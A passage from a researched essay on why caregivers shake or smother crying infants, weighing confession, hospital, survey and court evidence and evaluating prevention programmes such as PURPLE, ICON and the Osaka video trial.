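Nobody will run an experiment on whether adults repeat dangerous shaking, so the direct evidence comes from people who confessed to it. In *Abusive head trauma*, Adamsbaum, Grabar and colleagues (2010) examined 112 cases that doctors or others had referred to French courts as suspected abusive head trauma, an inflicted head injury in a young child (often called by an older name, shaken baby syndrome, when attributed to shaking). In 29 of the cases, involving 22 boys and seven girls, somebody had confessed to violence. All but two of these children were under a year old.

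Every confession described extremely violent shaking. In 55%, the person said they had shaken the child more than once, from two to 30 times, with an average of ten. According to the paper's summary, they repeated the shaking "because it stopped the infant's crying (62.5%)", but the summary does not specify what the 62.5% is a share of.

The 62.5% figure is almost certainly a share of the 16 people who admitted repeated shaking (55% of the 29 who confessed), which would mean ten people said they had shaken a baby again because shaking had stopped the crying. Ten out of 16 is exactly 62.5%, and the figure can't be a share of all 29, since 18 out of 29 is 62.1% and 19 is 65.5%. A law blog's account of the paper, *SBS* (2010), also treats the figure as a share of the repeat shakers. The ten make up about a third of those who confessed and 9% of all the cases.

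Later accounts have made the evidence look larger than it is. Sofmer's *Syndrome du bébé secoué* (2011), the report of a French public hearing on the diagnosis, describes a study of 112 children that found repeated shaking in 55% of cases. That figure refers to 16 of the 29 cases in which someone had confessed, not to about 62 of all 112 children. In the other 83 cases nobody had confessed, so the researchers had no account of how often the shaking happened or why.

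The accounts of these ten people are still worth taking seriously because they closely match the learning loop. According to *Encore trop d'idées reçues*, a report in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin of a talk by Caroline Rey-Salmon, one of the researchers, they gave this answer when asked why they had done it. In the blog's slightly different version, all of the repeat shakers said that they shook to stop the crying, and 62% said that the child would go to sleep afterwards. The difference matters because the loop requires that the crying did stop, and a person can shake a baby intending to stop its crying without ever having succeeded.

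Witts and Bruzek note that the French researchers thought the babies fell asleep because shaking had injured their brains. If so, the shaking stopped the crying by damaging the babies' ability to signal at all. An exhausted adult could easily mistake the result for the sleep of a baby who has settled, and the quiet would reinforce the shaking whether the baby was settled or injured.

The confessions lack the comparison that made the experiment with couples convincing. To show that quiet leads people to shake a baby again, we would need to know how often they did it again when the baby kept screaming. The French cases include 13 people who did not report repeated shaking, but the summary doesn't include how many of their babies went quiet the first time. Some of these people may have stopped because they were horrified by what they had done, and others because the baby was already in hospital.

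### Whether the confessions are reliable

Confessions in shaken baby cases are made to the police or a court, often with a prison sentence at stake. Findley, Rossant and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Confession Substitute for Science in Shaken Baby Syndrome/Abusive Head Trauma?* that researchers have accepted these confessions as true without examining the interrogations that produced them. They say interrogators use the medical findings to extract confessions, so a confession can't independently support the diagnosis. *Agreements and disagreements regarding "shaken baby syndrome"* adds that a frightened parent searching for an explanation may exaggerate something trivial, which others may then read as an admission.

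Most of this criticism would not apply to confessions made before any medical suspicion, but these are very rare. *Pathophysiological hypotheses of the triad in abusive infant shaking*, a systematic review, covered 95 cases with an admission, and in only four had the person confessed before doctors found anything. In the French study, all the confessions came from forensic investigations.

The evidence for the learning loop depends on whether people reported their reasons accurately, whereas the dispute over diagnosis is mainly about whether shaking caused the injuries. Someone who truthfully confesses to shaking a baby can still give a false reason. *Abusive head trauma in court*, a study of German criminal cases, cites the view that people who confess often choose the least shameful version of events, and "I was trying to stop the crying" sounds better than "I was furious". The German confessions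 also contained very little detail, partly because investigators hadn't asked for it. If an investigator does ask whether the shaking stopped the crying, a tired suspect may simply agree.

Repeated shaking is harder to explain as an excuse. Someone who wants to seem less guilty has little reason to volunteer that they shook a baby ten times, and an investigator needs only one episode to account for an injury. This makes it less likely that all 16 accounts of repeated shaking are attempts to look better, although false confessions remain possible because a person who gives in under pressure may agree to almost anything.

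*Prosecuting cases of abusive head trauma in Switzerland* reports that crying was the reason for the shaking in six of nine convictions. This finding also relies on what defendants admitted, and it doesn't establish that the shaking stopped the crying.

The students and parents in the experiments had no crime to conceal, and researchers could watch what they did, but they were soothing dolls in harmless ways. The people who confessed in the French cases were describing real violence against real babies, but nobody could check the reasons they gave. Relief from crying is probably part of the reason some people who shake a baby do it repeatedly. How often this happens is unknown, and no study has followed a caregiver from gentle rocking to dangerous shaking.

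The loop may explain why somebody shakes a baby a second time, but it explains the first time less well. Gradual shaping could lead to the first shaking, but a person who suddenly loses control has no earlier relief from shaking to learn from. To explain that first episode, we have to look at how the crying affects the person before anything has stopped it.

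## Crying as a trigger for child abuse

The usual explanation for a first episode of shaking is that the child's crying provokes it. According to the CDC page *About Abusive Head Trauma*, abusive head trauma often happens when a caregiver becomes angry or frustrated because a child is crying. The agency attributes about a third of child maltreatment deaths in the United States to such injuries. Carollo and colleagues put the number of reported American cases at about 1,300 a year, a quarter of them fatal.

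Researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on confessions by studying the ages of injured babies and anonymously surveying ordinary parents about their behaviour.

### The ages at which babies are injured

If crying triggers shaking, injuries should be most common around the ages when babies cry most. In 2006, Barr and two colleagues tested this with discharge records from Californian hospitals. Between October 1996 and the end of 2000, the hospitals recorded 273 admissions for shaken baby syndrome among children under 18 months. Admissions began at two to three weeks of age, rose to a clear peak at 10 to 13 weeks and fell to a low level by about 36 weeks.

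Crying follows a similar course from about the same starting age, although Barr's team placed its peak at five to six weeks. They concluded that early crying is the only likely cause of shaking that fits this pattern. Poverty or a father's violent temper, for instance, doesn't usually begin three weeks after a birth and fade by eight months. In 2007, Barr and three other colleagues examined whether publicly reported cases also gave evidence that crying was a trigger, and the CDC cites that study for its statement about anger and frustration.

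Several things may explain the lag of a month or more between the two peaks. Barr's team suggested that adults may shake some babies several times before a hospital sees them, as one would expect if the quiet that follows reinforces shaking. In the French cases, 16 people admitted repeated shaking, which gives this some support. Tiredness may also build up over weeks, or parents may cope as long as they believe the crying is about to end. Delays in seeking help probably add only a little to the lag. The National Children's Advocacy Center's 2026 bibliography, also titled *Abusive head trauma*, summarises a Norwegian study in which caregivers appeared to have delayed in 65% of suspected cases, but few people would wait five weeks with a seriously injured baby.

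The fragility of young babies doesn't explain the lag either. In *Guidance for a clinical and forensic diagnosis of pediatric abusive head trauma*, Concato, Galic Mihic and colleagues (2026) attribute this fragility to the infant's large head, poor head control and immature brain. These weaknesses are presumably greatest in the first weeks, so they should make injuries peak earlier than crying does.

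How well the curves match also depends on the choice of crying curve. In one of the two models that Vermillet and colleagues fitted, crying stays level until eight weeks and then falls. That curve has no early peak for the injuries to follow, and admissions keep rising for some weeks after crying begins to fall. I still expect that a cause specific to early infancy explains the Californian figures, and crying is the most plausible candidate.

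### What parents report in surveys

In 1997 and 1998, Dutch parents answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they did to stop their babies crying and returned it in a sealed envelope. It mixed questions such as "Have you ever slapped your infant to reduce its crying?" with 20 others about actions like offering a dummy. *Infant crying and abuse* (Reijneveld, van der Wal and colleagues, 2004) analysed the answers for 3,259 infants aged about one, three or six months. Among the parents of six-month-olds, 5.6% had smothered, slapped or shaken the baby at least once because of its crying, and a fifth of these parents had done more than one of the three.

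The share of parents who said they had ever shaken their baby was 1.0% at one month, 1.3% at three months and 3.4% at six months. If the three groups of families were otherwise alike, more than half of the parents who had shaken a baby by six months first did so after three months, when crying is normally declining. These answers therefore fit the crying curve less well than the Californian hospital admissions do. Perhaps parents have less patience with crying they think a baby should have outgrown, or handle an older baby more roughly because it seems sturdier.

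Researchers in Japan have asked caregivers similar questions at routine check-ups for babies aged three to four months. They asked about "violently shaking" a crying baby, because people might take the plain Japanese word for shaking to mean rocking. Yamada and Fujiwara (2014), in *Prevalence of Self-Reported Shaking and Smothering and Their Associations with Co-Sleeping*, surveyed 1,307 mothers in Kamagaya, a city near Tokyo. Fujiwara, Yamaoka and Morisaki (2016), in *Self-Reported Prevalence and Risk Factors for Shaking and Smothering Among Mothers*, had answers from 6,487 mothers across Aichi Prefecture. Isumi and Fujiwara (2017), in *Synergistic Effects of Unintended Pregnancy and Young Motherhood on Shaking and Smothering*, studied 4,159 caregivers in Nagoya, the prefecture's capital.

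| Survey | Period covered | Shaking | Smothering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reijneveld and colleagues, Netherlands, six-month-olds | Since birth | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Yamada and Fujiwara, Kamagaya | Past month | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Fujiwara and colleagues, Aichi | Past month | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Isumi and Fujiwara, Nagoya | Past month | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The Japanese papers describe their rates as similar to Western ones, but the Dutch parents reported on the baby's whole life and the Japanese parents on a single month. Taken at face value, the answers imply that shaking was considerably more common in Kamagaya and Aichi than in the Netherlands. But the answers may not mean the same thing, since parents and researchers may understand "violent shaking" differently, as Yamada and Fujiwara concede.

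The rates in Nagoya may be lower because parents answered more cautiously. Their questionnaire carried the child's identification number, which the researchers used to link the answers to pregnancy records, and a parent who noticed it might well have hesitated to admit anything. Nagoya's response rate was much higher than Aichi's (93% against 68%), which should have brought in more at-risk families.

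Self-reported shaking is far more common than diagnosed injury. Concato and colleagues cite estimates of 14 to 40 cases of abusive head trauma per 100,000 children, whereas the self-reported rate of 3.4% is 3,400 per 100,000. By this crude comparison, roughly 85 to 240 parents report shaking a baby for every diagnosed case. Most reported shaking is therefore probably milder than the violence in the French confessions, though some serious shaking must also go undiagnosed.

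### Smothering and the people who can hear

A parent who covers a crying baby's mouth is acting directly on the distress signal. This can't feed the baby or ease its pain. Its only benefit to the parent is muffling the noise, which it does even if the baby is still trying to cry. Respondents to the Japanese surveys reported how often in the past month they had covered a baby's mouth with a hand, a cushion or something similar. Shaking is harder to interpret because it can grow out of rocking meant to comfort the baby, or be an outburst of rage with no aim.

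Isumi and Fujiwara define smothering as intentional suffocation, but their question would also cover holding a hand over the baby's mouth for a second. Many of the parents who answered yes may not have meant to stop the baby's breathing, but they were still silencing the baby in a way that could kill.

Smothering also helps explain why a parent might silence a baby when leaving the room would be easier. Yamada and Fujiwara and the Aichi team both note that Japanese caregivers tend to worry that crying will disturb grandparents or neighbours. Going out to the garden would spare the parent the noise, but the neighbours would still hear it.

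In Kamagaya, eight of the 139 mothers who lived with grandparents (5.8%) had smothered their baby, compared with 23 of the other 1,168 (2.0%). Shaking, which does less to keep a baby from being heard, was about as common in both groups. In Aichi, the odds of smothering were almost six times as high for mothers living on the tenth floor or above as for mothers living on the ground floor.

Worry about neighbours could plausibly explain these differences, but the evidence is weak. Only 136 of the Aichi mothers lived that high up, and they had raised odds of shaking too. So did mothers in detached houses, who share no walls with neighbours. The Aichi study also doesn't list living with grandparents as a risk factor for either shaking or smothering.

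Mothers who shake their baby often smother it too. In Aichi, 255 mothers had shaken their baby and 178 had smothered theirs, including 80 who had done both. If the acts were unrelated, about seven mothers would have done both. Whatever leads a mother to do one seems to make her much more likely to do the other.

### What turns soothing into silencing

Inconsolable crying strains almost any caregiver. Davila and colleagues observed that all the parents' care of a simulated infant declined. Because the infant was simulated, differences between the parents can't be explained by some having more difficult babies. But becoming brusque with a doll is much less serious than hurting a child, and most parents who become brusque never go that far.

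Parents' perception of crying seems to matter as well as the amount. In the Dutch survey, 6.1% of parents who had ever thought their baby's crying excessive reported a harmful act, compared with 2.2% of other parents. Babies who had cried for more than three hours a day on more than three days of the previous week were no more likely than others to have suffered a harmful act. Reijneveld and colleagues concluded that the duration of crying at a given moment matters less than the parents' long-term perception of it.

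The data are thin support for that conclusion. Only 146 babies had cried so much, and the parents of five of them reported a harmful act. The question about how long babies cried also covered one week, while the harm could have happened at any time since birth. A baby who cried for hours at six weeks may be calm at six months. A parent who has slapped a baby also has a motive to remember the crying as excessive.

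Yamada and Fujiwara asked separately how much the baby cried and how stressful the mother found it. After they adjusted for the amount of crying, mothers under high stress had about three times the odds of shaking their baby, and three and a half times the odds of smothering it, compared with mothers under moderate stress. Heavy crying still predicted shaking after adjustment for stress, but it no longer clearly predicted smothering. This would fit with mothers smothering mainly to relieve their own distress, though only 31 mothers in the survey had smothered a baby.

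Exhaustion is harder to study because none of these surveys measured sleep. They did measure depression, which often accompanies exhaustion. In Aichi, 8.9% of mothers with high scores on a depression questionnaire had shaken their baby, compared with 3.4% of the others. (The paper's table reverses these two figures, but its odds ratio shows that the order given here is correct.) In Nagoya, the gap was wider for smothering, at 7.2% against 1.2%. Depression may make crying harder to bear, but months of crying can also make a parent depressed, and a survey taken at one time can't separate these effects.

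A parent may also take the crying personally, as hostility or as proof of their own failure. Under Kirkland's attribution model, this would make the parent less sympathetic. The surveys didn't record what parents thought the crying meant. Isumi and Fujiwara found that shaking was twice as common after an unintended pregnancy (3.2% against 1.6%), and a parent who hadn't planned on a baby may be more likely to resent its demands. But most women in their "unintended" group had described the pregnancy as "unexpected but happy", so resentment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

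Parents who were abused as children are more likely to maltreat their own. *Handgrip force of maltreating mothers in reaction to infant signals* (Compier-de Block et al., 2015) suggests that abusive parents do not find crying more unpleasant than other parents do. In the experiment, mothers squeezed a handgrip at full strength and then tried to squeeze it at half strength while listening to recordings of babies crying and laughing. Mothers with a record of maltreatment used too much force more often than other mothers, although the two groups rated the sounds similarly. The maltreating mothers also squeezed too hard when the babies were laughing, so their difficulty may lie in controlling force around babies generally rather than in a particular dislike of crying.

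### Barr's account and the parents who do no harm

Barr (2012), in *Preventing abusive head trauma resulting from a failure of normal interaction*, argues that abusive head trauma results when the ordinary exchange between a crying baby and a caregiver breaks down. This exchange happens many times a day and usually goes well enough. Barr thinks inconsolable crying is usually normal, though clinicians have tended to treat it as a sign that something is wrong with the baby, the caregiver or their relationship. On his account, the abuse doesn't require an abnormal baby or an abnormal relationship. Barr (2014), in *Crying as a trigger for abusive head trauma*, extends the argument to colic.

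Most parents hear the same crying and do no harm. Even among the Aichi mothers who thought their baby cried "a lot" or "to some extent", about 93% reported no violent shaking in the previous month. The people who cause serious injuries also aren't a random sample of those who hear babies cry. According to *Characteristics and Popularity of Videos of Abusive Head Trauma Prevention* (2024), they are most often men acting alone, although women provide most of the care for young babies. In the Norwegian study, professionals had already recorded a concern about illness, injuries or the parents' coping in 62% of the cases where investigators judged the injuries to be inflicted, compared with 36% of the cases they could not decide.

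Barr and his critics are partly answering different questions. Crying may explain why abuse clusters in early infancy, while depression, isolation or poor control of force helps to explain which adults commit it. Calling the interaction normal reasonably describes the baby's part in it, but is less convincing for an adult who was already struggling before the crying began.

Barr's account has a practical advantage, though. About 58% of the Aichi mothers who had shaken their baby said that it cried "not so much" or "not at all". Mothers whose babies cried little were individually less likely to shake them, but there were many more of these mothers. A programme that helped only families whose babies cry more than most would miss most of the mothers who shake, which is a good reason to talk to all new parents about crying, if that works.

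### The dispute over diagnosing shaking

Doctors rarely see anyone shake a baby, so they have to infer it from injuries. From the early 1970s, many relied on a triad of findings: bleeding beneath the brain's outer membrane, bleeding in the retinas and signs of disturbed brain function. When nobody could offer a plausible alternative explanation, they took the triad as evidence of violent shaking. Concato and colleagues now advise against diagnosing shaking from the triad alone. The same findings can result from accidents or illnesses, including genetic bleeding disorders and malformed blood vessels, so doctors have to investigate these causes too.

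Paediatric organisations accept that the diagnosis is difficult but maintain that abusive head trauma is real and that doctors can identify it from the whole clinical picture. Critics doubt that doctors are so careful in practice. The *Abusive head trauma* bibliography summarises a 2025 article in which Lynøe and Eriksson accuse the American Academy of Pediatrics of including shaken baby syndrome in a broader diagnosis partly to protect it from challenge. They suspect that the academy has put protecting children ahead of getting the science right, and that some innocent families have been separated as a result.

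The matter is hard to settle with clinical records, as a study by Smith-Dewey and colleagues (2026) shows. Specialists diagnosed abuse in 78% of 492 children under two with bleeding beneath the membrane, and in 77% of the 266 who had no outward sign of a blow to the head. The researchers stress that specialists often do not diagnose abuse, but a critic could as easily stress that they usually do. Neither percentage shows how many of the diagnoses were right, because nobody had an independent record of what had happened to the children.

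Courts have become more sceptical. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Darryl Nieves* (2025) concerned two men prosecuted in separate cases in which the children had symptoms associated with the triad. WTOP's *NJ high court rules shaken baby syndrome testimony unreliable and inadmissible* (2025) reports a six-to-one ruling that prosecutors could not use expert testimony about the syndrome at either trial. New Jersey's test required the relevant scientific fields to generally accept the basis of such testimony, and the court found no general acceptance in biomechanics, the study of physical forces on the body.

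The ruling covers only diagnoses of injury from shaking alone, according to the Criminal Defense Newsletter's *New Jersey Supreme Court opinion* (2026). The judges did not find that shaking a baby is safe. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Bans ‘Shaken Baby Syndrome’ Evidence in Nationwide First* (2025) describes New Jersey as the first state to block the theory where investigators find no other injury, such as bruising or neck damage.

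In September 2026, an appeal court in Ontario acquitted Jennifer Gaskin of the manslaughter of her ten-week-old son. Two medical experts had testified at her trial that he died of shaken baby syndrome. *How has medical understanding of 'shaken baby syndrome' evolved?* (Alberga, 2026) reports that the court called the syndrome "discredited" and held that unreliable expert evidence had contributed to a wrongful conviction.

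Such mistakes mean that hospital counts include some children whom nobody abused. The counts also leave out abused children whose injuries doctors missed, and Concato and colleagues suspect there are many. The two errors may not cancel out. Misdiagnoses spread evenly across ages would have blurred the peak in the Californian admissions without creating it. But if an illness that resembles the effects of shaking is most common at two or three months, it could have produced part of the peak.

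Crying can also influence the diagnosis of abuse. Concato and colleagues list a report of inconsolable crying among the details that may lead doctors to diagnose it, so a doctor who hears that a baby had been screaming for hours may be more likely to suspect shaking. Their review also lists crying as a symptom of milder head injuries. Some babies may have cried because they were already hurt or ill, and their parents' truthful accounts would then make crying look like the trigger for an assault that never happened.

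The surveys avoid this problem because a mother can report covering her baby's mouth whether or not a doctor diagnosed abuse. They are better evidence than hospital records that crying leads some parents to violence, but they provide little evidence of how often that violence causes serious injury. For that, researchers still depend on counts of diagnosed cases, which can fall because doctors have become more cautious about diagnosing abuse, even if parents are shaking babies as often as before.

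## Prevention programmes for infant shaking and their results

The best-known programmes against infant shaking advise parents, roughly, to lay a crying baby in the cot, shut the door and step away for about ten minutes. Hospitals and health services run these programmes for new parents, usually starting within days of the birth. Parents mostly like them and learn from them, but the evidence that they prevent injuries is much weaker.

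### What the programmes try to change

Carollo and colleagues note that many parents mistake the normal peak in crying for a medical condition. Brose, Mytton and colleagues interviewed 53 managers and health workers in England for *Healthcare leaders and professionals’ perspectives of the ICON programme* (2025). Some described parents who would not accept that babies just cry and suspected reflux, colic or constipation. One GP gave babies medicine because the parents asked for it, despite believing that only time would help.

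The programmes also teach that some crying stops on its own, and that nobody has failed if it continues. Parents who believe that a good parent can and must stop the crying, and who have tried everything, are left with only two options, which are to fail or to try something more forceful.

Correcting these beliefs may not be enough when a parent can't bear the noise, so the programmes also teach parents to put the baby down somewhere safe and walk away for a few minutes. Getting out of earshot is usually a poor response to a distress signal because it leaves the need unmet. During inconsolable crying, though, the parent has already tried the obvious remedies, and a few minutes alone in a cot do the baby little harm. The baby can still breathe behind a closed door, and other people can still hear her, whereas a hand over her mouth could stop her breathing and muffle her cries.

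Walking away should be easy to learn because it brings the parent immediate relief, as a violent way of stopping the noise would. But the same relief could teach a parent to leave the room whenever the baby cries, even when the baby is hungry. The programmes therefore put comforting first. Veeva's trial-register entry *Prevention of shaken baby syndrome* lists as one goal that parents increase their contact with a crying baby but walk away if they are frustrated.

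Guilt is one reason parents find it hard to step away from a crying baby, and a nurse can reduce it by telling a mother that it is all right to take a break. According to Brose and colleagues, some parents feel guilty about putting a crying baby down even for a couple of minutes, so staff explain how this differs from leaving a baby to "cry it out". This reassurance helps less when a mother is worried about disturbing her neighbours.

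### The Period of PURPLE Crying and ICON

The National Center on Shaken Baby Syndrome, an American charity, developed the Period of PURPLE Crying programme. The letters stand for a peak in the second month, unexpected crying, resistance to soothing, a pain-like face, long-lasting bouts and evening crying. Parents are taught not to take a baby's pained expression as proof of pain, which is right for most healthy babies but could mislead the parents of the few who are ill.

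*Period of PURPLE Crying*, a US government review by the Title IV-E Prevention Services Clearinghouse, describes up to three "doses" of the programme, of which only the first is compulsory. In the first, staff give parents a ten-page booklet and a video within two weeks of the birth, and ask them to repeat back the main messages. In the second, doctors or home visitors can remind parents of these messages over the next three months. The third is a public campaign, which can reach people who missed the first two.

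ICON is a British programme that health services across England have introduced since 2018. The University of Bristol lists ICON's four messages as "Infant crying is normal", "Comforting methods can help", "It's ok to walk away" and "Never, ever shake a baby". Brose and colleagues word the second as "Comforting strategies work". The university's wording is safer, since a parent who has heard that comforting works may blame themselves when it doesn't.

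Staff are meant to deliver these messages on five occasions, from the hospital stay to a check-up at six to eight weeks. But some midwives hand over a leaflet without discussing it, and only one of the GPs Brose and colleagues interviewed had received training or delivered the messages.

### The early results from New York

In 1998, the neurosurgeon Mark Dias and his colleagues started an influential programme in upstate New York to educate parents about infant shaking. It took less than 15 minutes and cost less than $10 per baby, according to HealthDay's *Education effort reduces shaken baby syndrome risk*. Nurses sought out fathers, and parents signed a statement that they had received and understood the information. The rate of abusive head injuries fell by 47% over six years, and *Preventing abusive head trauma among infants and young children* (Dias, Smith and colleagues, 2005) concluded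 that such a programme can significantly reduce these injuries.

Twenty hospitals in New York's Hudson Valley then tried a similar programme, which Altman, Canter and colleagues (2011) evaluated in *Parent Education by Maternity Nurses and Prevention of Abusive Head Trauma*. Shaking injuries there fell by 75%. At least 18 American states passed laws requiring hospitals to teach new parents about abusive head trauma, probably because of these results, though Pennsylvania passed its law in 2002, before either team published.

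Both studies compared the years after the programme began with the years before. Such comparisons are treacherous because health services often act after a bad run of cases. A manager told Brose and colleagues about an English area that had nine serious cases, promoted ICON and saw its numbers drop the following year. The numbers would probably have dropped anyway, since an ordinary year usually follows an exceptionally bad one. The area was in the position of the father who switched on the vacuum cleaner just before the crying ended. (The manager was more careful than he was, and called the apparent success "more a feeling".)

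*Association of a Postnatal Parent Education Program for Abusive Head Trauma* (Dias, Rottmund and colleagues, 2017) describes a Utah study that gives another reason for caution. In that study, lower rates of abuse were also associated with hearing advice about car seats, sleeping positions and bathwater temperature. Advice about bathwater is very unlikely to prevent shaking, so perhaps the parents who take in any advice were already unlikely to shake a baby.

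### What mothers learned in the randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign parents to the programme at random. In *Effectiveness of Educational Materials Designed to Change Knowledge and Behaviors Regarding Crying*, Barr, Rivara and colleagues (2009) assigned 1,374 mothers in the Seattle area to PURPLE and 1,364 to a control group, then telephoned them two months after the birth. On average, the PURPLE mothers scored higher on knowledge about crying (69.5 against 63.3) and very slightly higher on knowledge about shaking (84.8 against 83.5). They were also more likely to have told other people about the dangers of shaking and about walking away when frustrated.

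However, the two groups responded to crying in much the same way, even when they couldn't soothe the baby. Fujiwara, Isumi and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of an Educational Video in Maternity Wards to Prevent Self-Reported Shaking*, credit the Seattle trial and a similar one in Vancouver with getting more mothers to walk away, but the Seattle trial's summary reports only that more mothers passed the advice on.

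The PURPLE mothers also reported more distress in their babies. The mothers were assigned at random, so the babies are unlikely to have differed much at the start. The mothers may have noticed more crying, or admitted to more, after learning that it was normal. They may also have let their babies cry longer, but this seems less likely because the two groups responded to crying in similar ways.

One of PURPLE's main goals is to make parents less frustrated by crying. The Title IV-E Prevention Services Clearinghouse found no effect on frustration in either of two trials, which included 3,806 mothers in total. Mothers learned that the crying was normal but apparently found it just as hard to bear. In July 2025 the clearinghouse concluded that PURPLE did not meet its criteria for a rating, because no sufficiently rigorous study had found a benefit in any outcome it counts.

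### Results across whole states

The trials were far too small to show whether the programmes prevent injuries. At a rate of 30 cases of abusive head trauma per 100,000 babies, researchers would expect fewer than one case among the babies of all the mothers in the Seattle trial. They therefore turned to the hospital records of whole states.

Zolotor, Runyan and colleagues (2015) examined the introduction of PURPLE in every maternity hospital in the state in *Effectiveness of a Statewide Abusive Head Trauma Prevention Program in North Carolina*. The programme reached 88% of the parents of newborns, and the researchers expected it to halve the rate of abusive head trauma. Instead, the rate in the first year of life went from 34.0 to 36.0 per 100,000 a year, while in five other states it went from 33.2 to 33.4.

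After allowing for unemployment and mortgage foreclosures, the researchers estimated that PURPLE had prevented 1.4 cases per 100,000. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 13.3 cases prevented to 10.5 added. Halving the rate would have prevented 17, so a halving is very unlikely, but the results don't rule out a reduction of a third.

Desmond Runyan, one of the researchers, suggested in HealthDay's *Shaken baby syndrome program didn't reduce injuies* that the recession of 2007 to 2009 might have hidden an improvement, because earlier studies had linked recessions to more abuse. That is possible, but the other five states went through the same recession and their average rate barely changed. For the recession to explain the difference, it would have to have hurt North Carolina in some way not reflected in unemployment and foreclosure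 figures. Bias against the programme is unlikely to explain the disappointing result, since Ronald Barr, who helped to create PURPLE and jointly registered its trademark, co-wrote the paper.

The share of calls to a nurse advice line that concerned crying and no other symptom did fall, by 20% for babies under three months and by 12% for older babies. Zolotor and colleagues took this as partial support for the programme. But a call to an advice line is a parent's distress signal, and parents may have called less because they were less worried or because they had concluded that nobody could help. The first explanation is more likely, given how many parents find the information reassuring, but call rates don't measure how well parents were coping with a baby who kept crying.

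Pennsylvania's programme was similar to New York's, and Dias also led the study of it. Between 2003 and 2013, hospitals asked the parents of nearly 1.6 million newborns to read a brochure, watch an eight-minute video, put questions to a nurse and sign a statement. The rate of hospital admissions for abusive head trauma among children under two rose from 24.1 to 26.6 per 100,000, while it fell from 22.4 to 22.0 in five states without such a programme. Chance could explain the difference between those changes, but among one-year-olds Pennsylvania did significantly worse than the other states.

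The parents thought they had benefited. In a survey on the maternity wards, 95% of the mothers who answered the question said they had learned a lot about calming themselves. Seven months later, 109 of 143 parents remembered thinking of the information while their child was crying, although half of those who received this later survey did not return it.

Poor delivery may not explain Pennsylvania's result, because North Carolina delivered its programme much more faithfully and saw no fall either. In Pennsylvania, only about a fifth of the parents surveyed on the wards had both read the brochure and watched the video, and about 5% had received every part of the programme. Dias and colleagues also tried reminders at doctors' offices in 16 counties, but just 30% of the offices took part.

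Results were more encouraging in British Columbia, where Barr and his colleagues followed PURPLE for eight years and reported a 35% fall in shaken baby syndrome (UBC News, *B.C. program reduces shaken baby syndrome by 35 per cent*, 2018). The Title IV-E Prevention Services Clearinghouse rated the evidence low because the study design could not separate the programme's effect from other possible causes, and Fujiwara and colleagues describe the reduction as unconfirmed. The result doesn't contradict the one from North Carolina, where the confidence interval just included a 35% fall.

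### The Osaka trial

A few thousand parents are enough for a trial that measures shaking parents admit to, because this is much more common than diagnosed injury. Fujiwara and colleagues ran such a trial in Osaka Prefecture, Japan, with mothers who gave birth between October 2014 and January 2015. They randomly assigned whole hospitals, and 22 hospitals in each group completed the study.

Mothers in one group of hospitals watched an 11-minute video before going home. It explained the peak in crying and suggested holding, feeding, swaddling, rhythmic movement or taking a break in another room. It also used a computer simulation and an anatomical doll to show what shaking does inside a baby's skull, and warned mothers never to smother a baby. Mothers in the other hospitals could watch the video only after the study. At the one-month check-up, both groups returned an anonymous questionnaire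 about the previous month, which had the same questions about shaking and smothering as the Japanese surveys.

| | Control hospitals | Video hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers who returned the questionnaire | 69.3% | 47.2% |
| Had violently shaken the baby | 27 of 1,597 (1.69%) | 2 of 1,058 (0.19%) |
| Had covered the baby's mouth | 16 of 1,597 (1.00%) | 7 of 1,058 (0.66%) |
| Had walked away from unsoothable crying | 34.6% | 37.8% |
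| Knowledge of crying (out of 100) | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| Knowledge of shaking (out of 100) | 92.9 | 97.4 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of shaking were 88% lower with the video (confidence interval 46% to 97% lower). The odds of smothering were 42% lower, but chance could easily explain that result, since the interval ran from 77% lower to 45% higher. The groups did not differ significantly in walking away, in other active ways of coping or in how they talked themselves through the crying.

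Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that parents may need to see what shaking does more than they need advice about managing crying. If so, the video discouraged shaking without making mothers noticeably more likely to walk away from a crying baby, and some presumably put up with the noise. The researchers also note that one month may be too early to see a change in coping, as crying had not yet peaked.

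The main reason for doubt is the video group's lower response rate. If its mothers had replied at the same rate as the control group, about 520 more of them would have answered. If 25 of those, or about one in twenty, had shaken their babies, the difference between the groups would disappear. A mother who has shaken her baby has good reason not to fill in a form about it after watching a simulation of the damage, a possibility the researchers also raise.

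The video may also have changed the answers of mothers who did reply. Some may have been too ashamed to admit shaking their baby, and others may have compared what they did with the simulation and decided it wasn't violent. But 15% of the control group had watched the video and 9% of the video group had not, which would make the video look less effective than it was. The 88% reduction is probably an overestimate, but the trial is still some evidence that a short film can discourage shaking.

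### Whether mothers kept smothering

The Osaka figures suggest that parents who learn not to shake a crying baby may still silence it in other ways. Seven mothers in the video group reported smothering. About eleven would have done so if the video had had no effect on smothering, and about one if smothering had fallen as steeply as shaking.

The figures only weakly support that idea. The video told mothers not to shake or smother their babies, though it demonstrated only the harm from shaking. Only one of the two results was statistically significant, but that does not show that the effects differed. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, treating the two outcomes as independent, suggests that a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time if the video had reduced both acts equally. If many mothers had switched from shaking to smothering, smothering should have been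 more common in the video group, but it was slightly less common.

PURPLE and ICON would make a better test, because their main messages forbid shaking but don't mention smothering. Fujiwara and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had not yet explored how to prevent smothering. Researchers could ask parents who had been through either programme the same two questions. If shaking fell while smothering stayed level or rose, that would be a real case of one way of silencing a baby persisting after another was forbidden.

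### Pooled results and the problem of rare injuries

Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Parenting Programs in Preventing Abusive Head Trauma*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that programmes improved parents' knowledge and led more of them to use safe ways of coping with inconsolable crying. They found no overall effect on the number of injuries or on parents' ability to control their emotions. Injuries fell only in comparisons with earlier years, the design most likely to overstate a programme's effect.

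The results from North Carolina and Pennsylvania are hard to reconcile with the idea that these programmes generally halve shaking injuries, as in New York. A modest benefit is still possible and would be worthwhile. At $10 a baby, teaching the parents of 100,000 babies costs $1 million, and a 10% reduction would spare about three babies a severe injury or death.

Nobody is likely to confirm an effect that small in a trial. A common approximation for the number of babies needed in each group is

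7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

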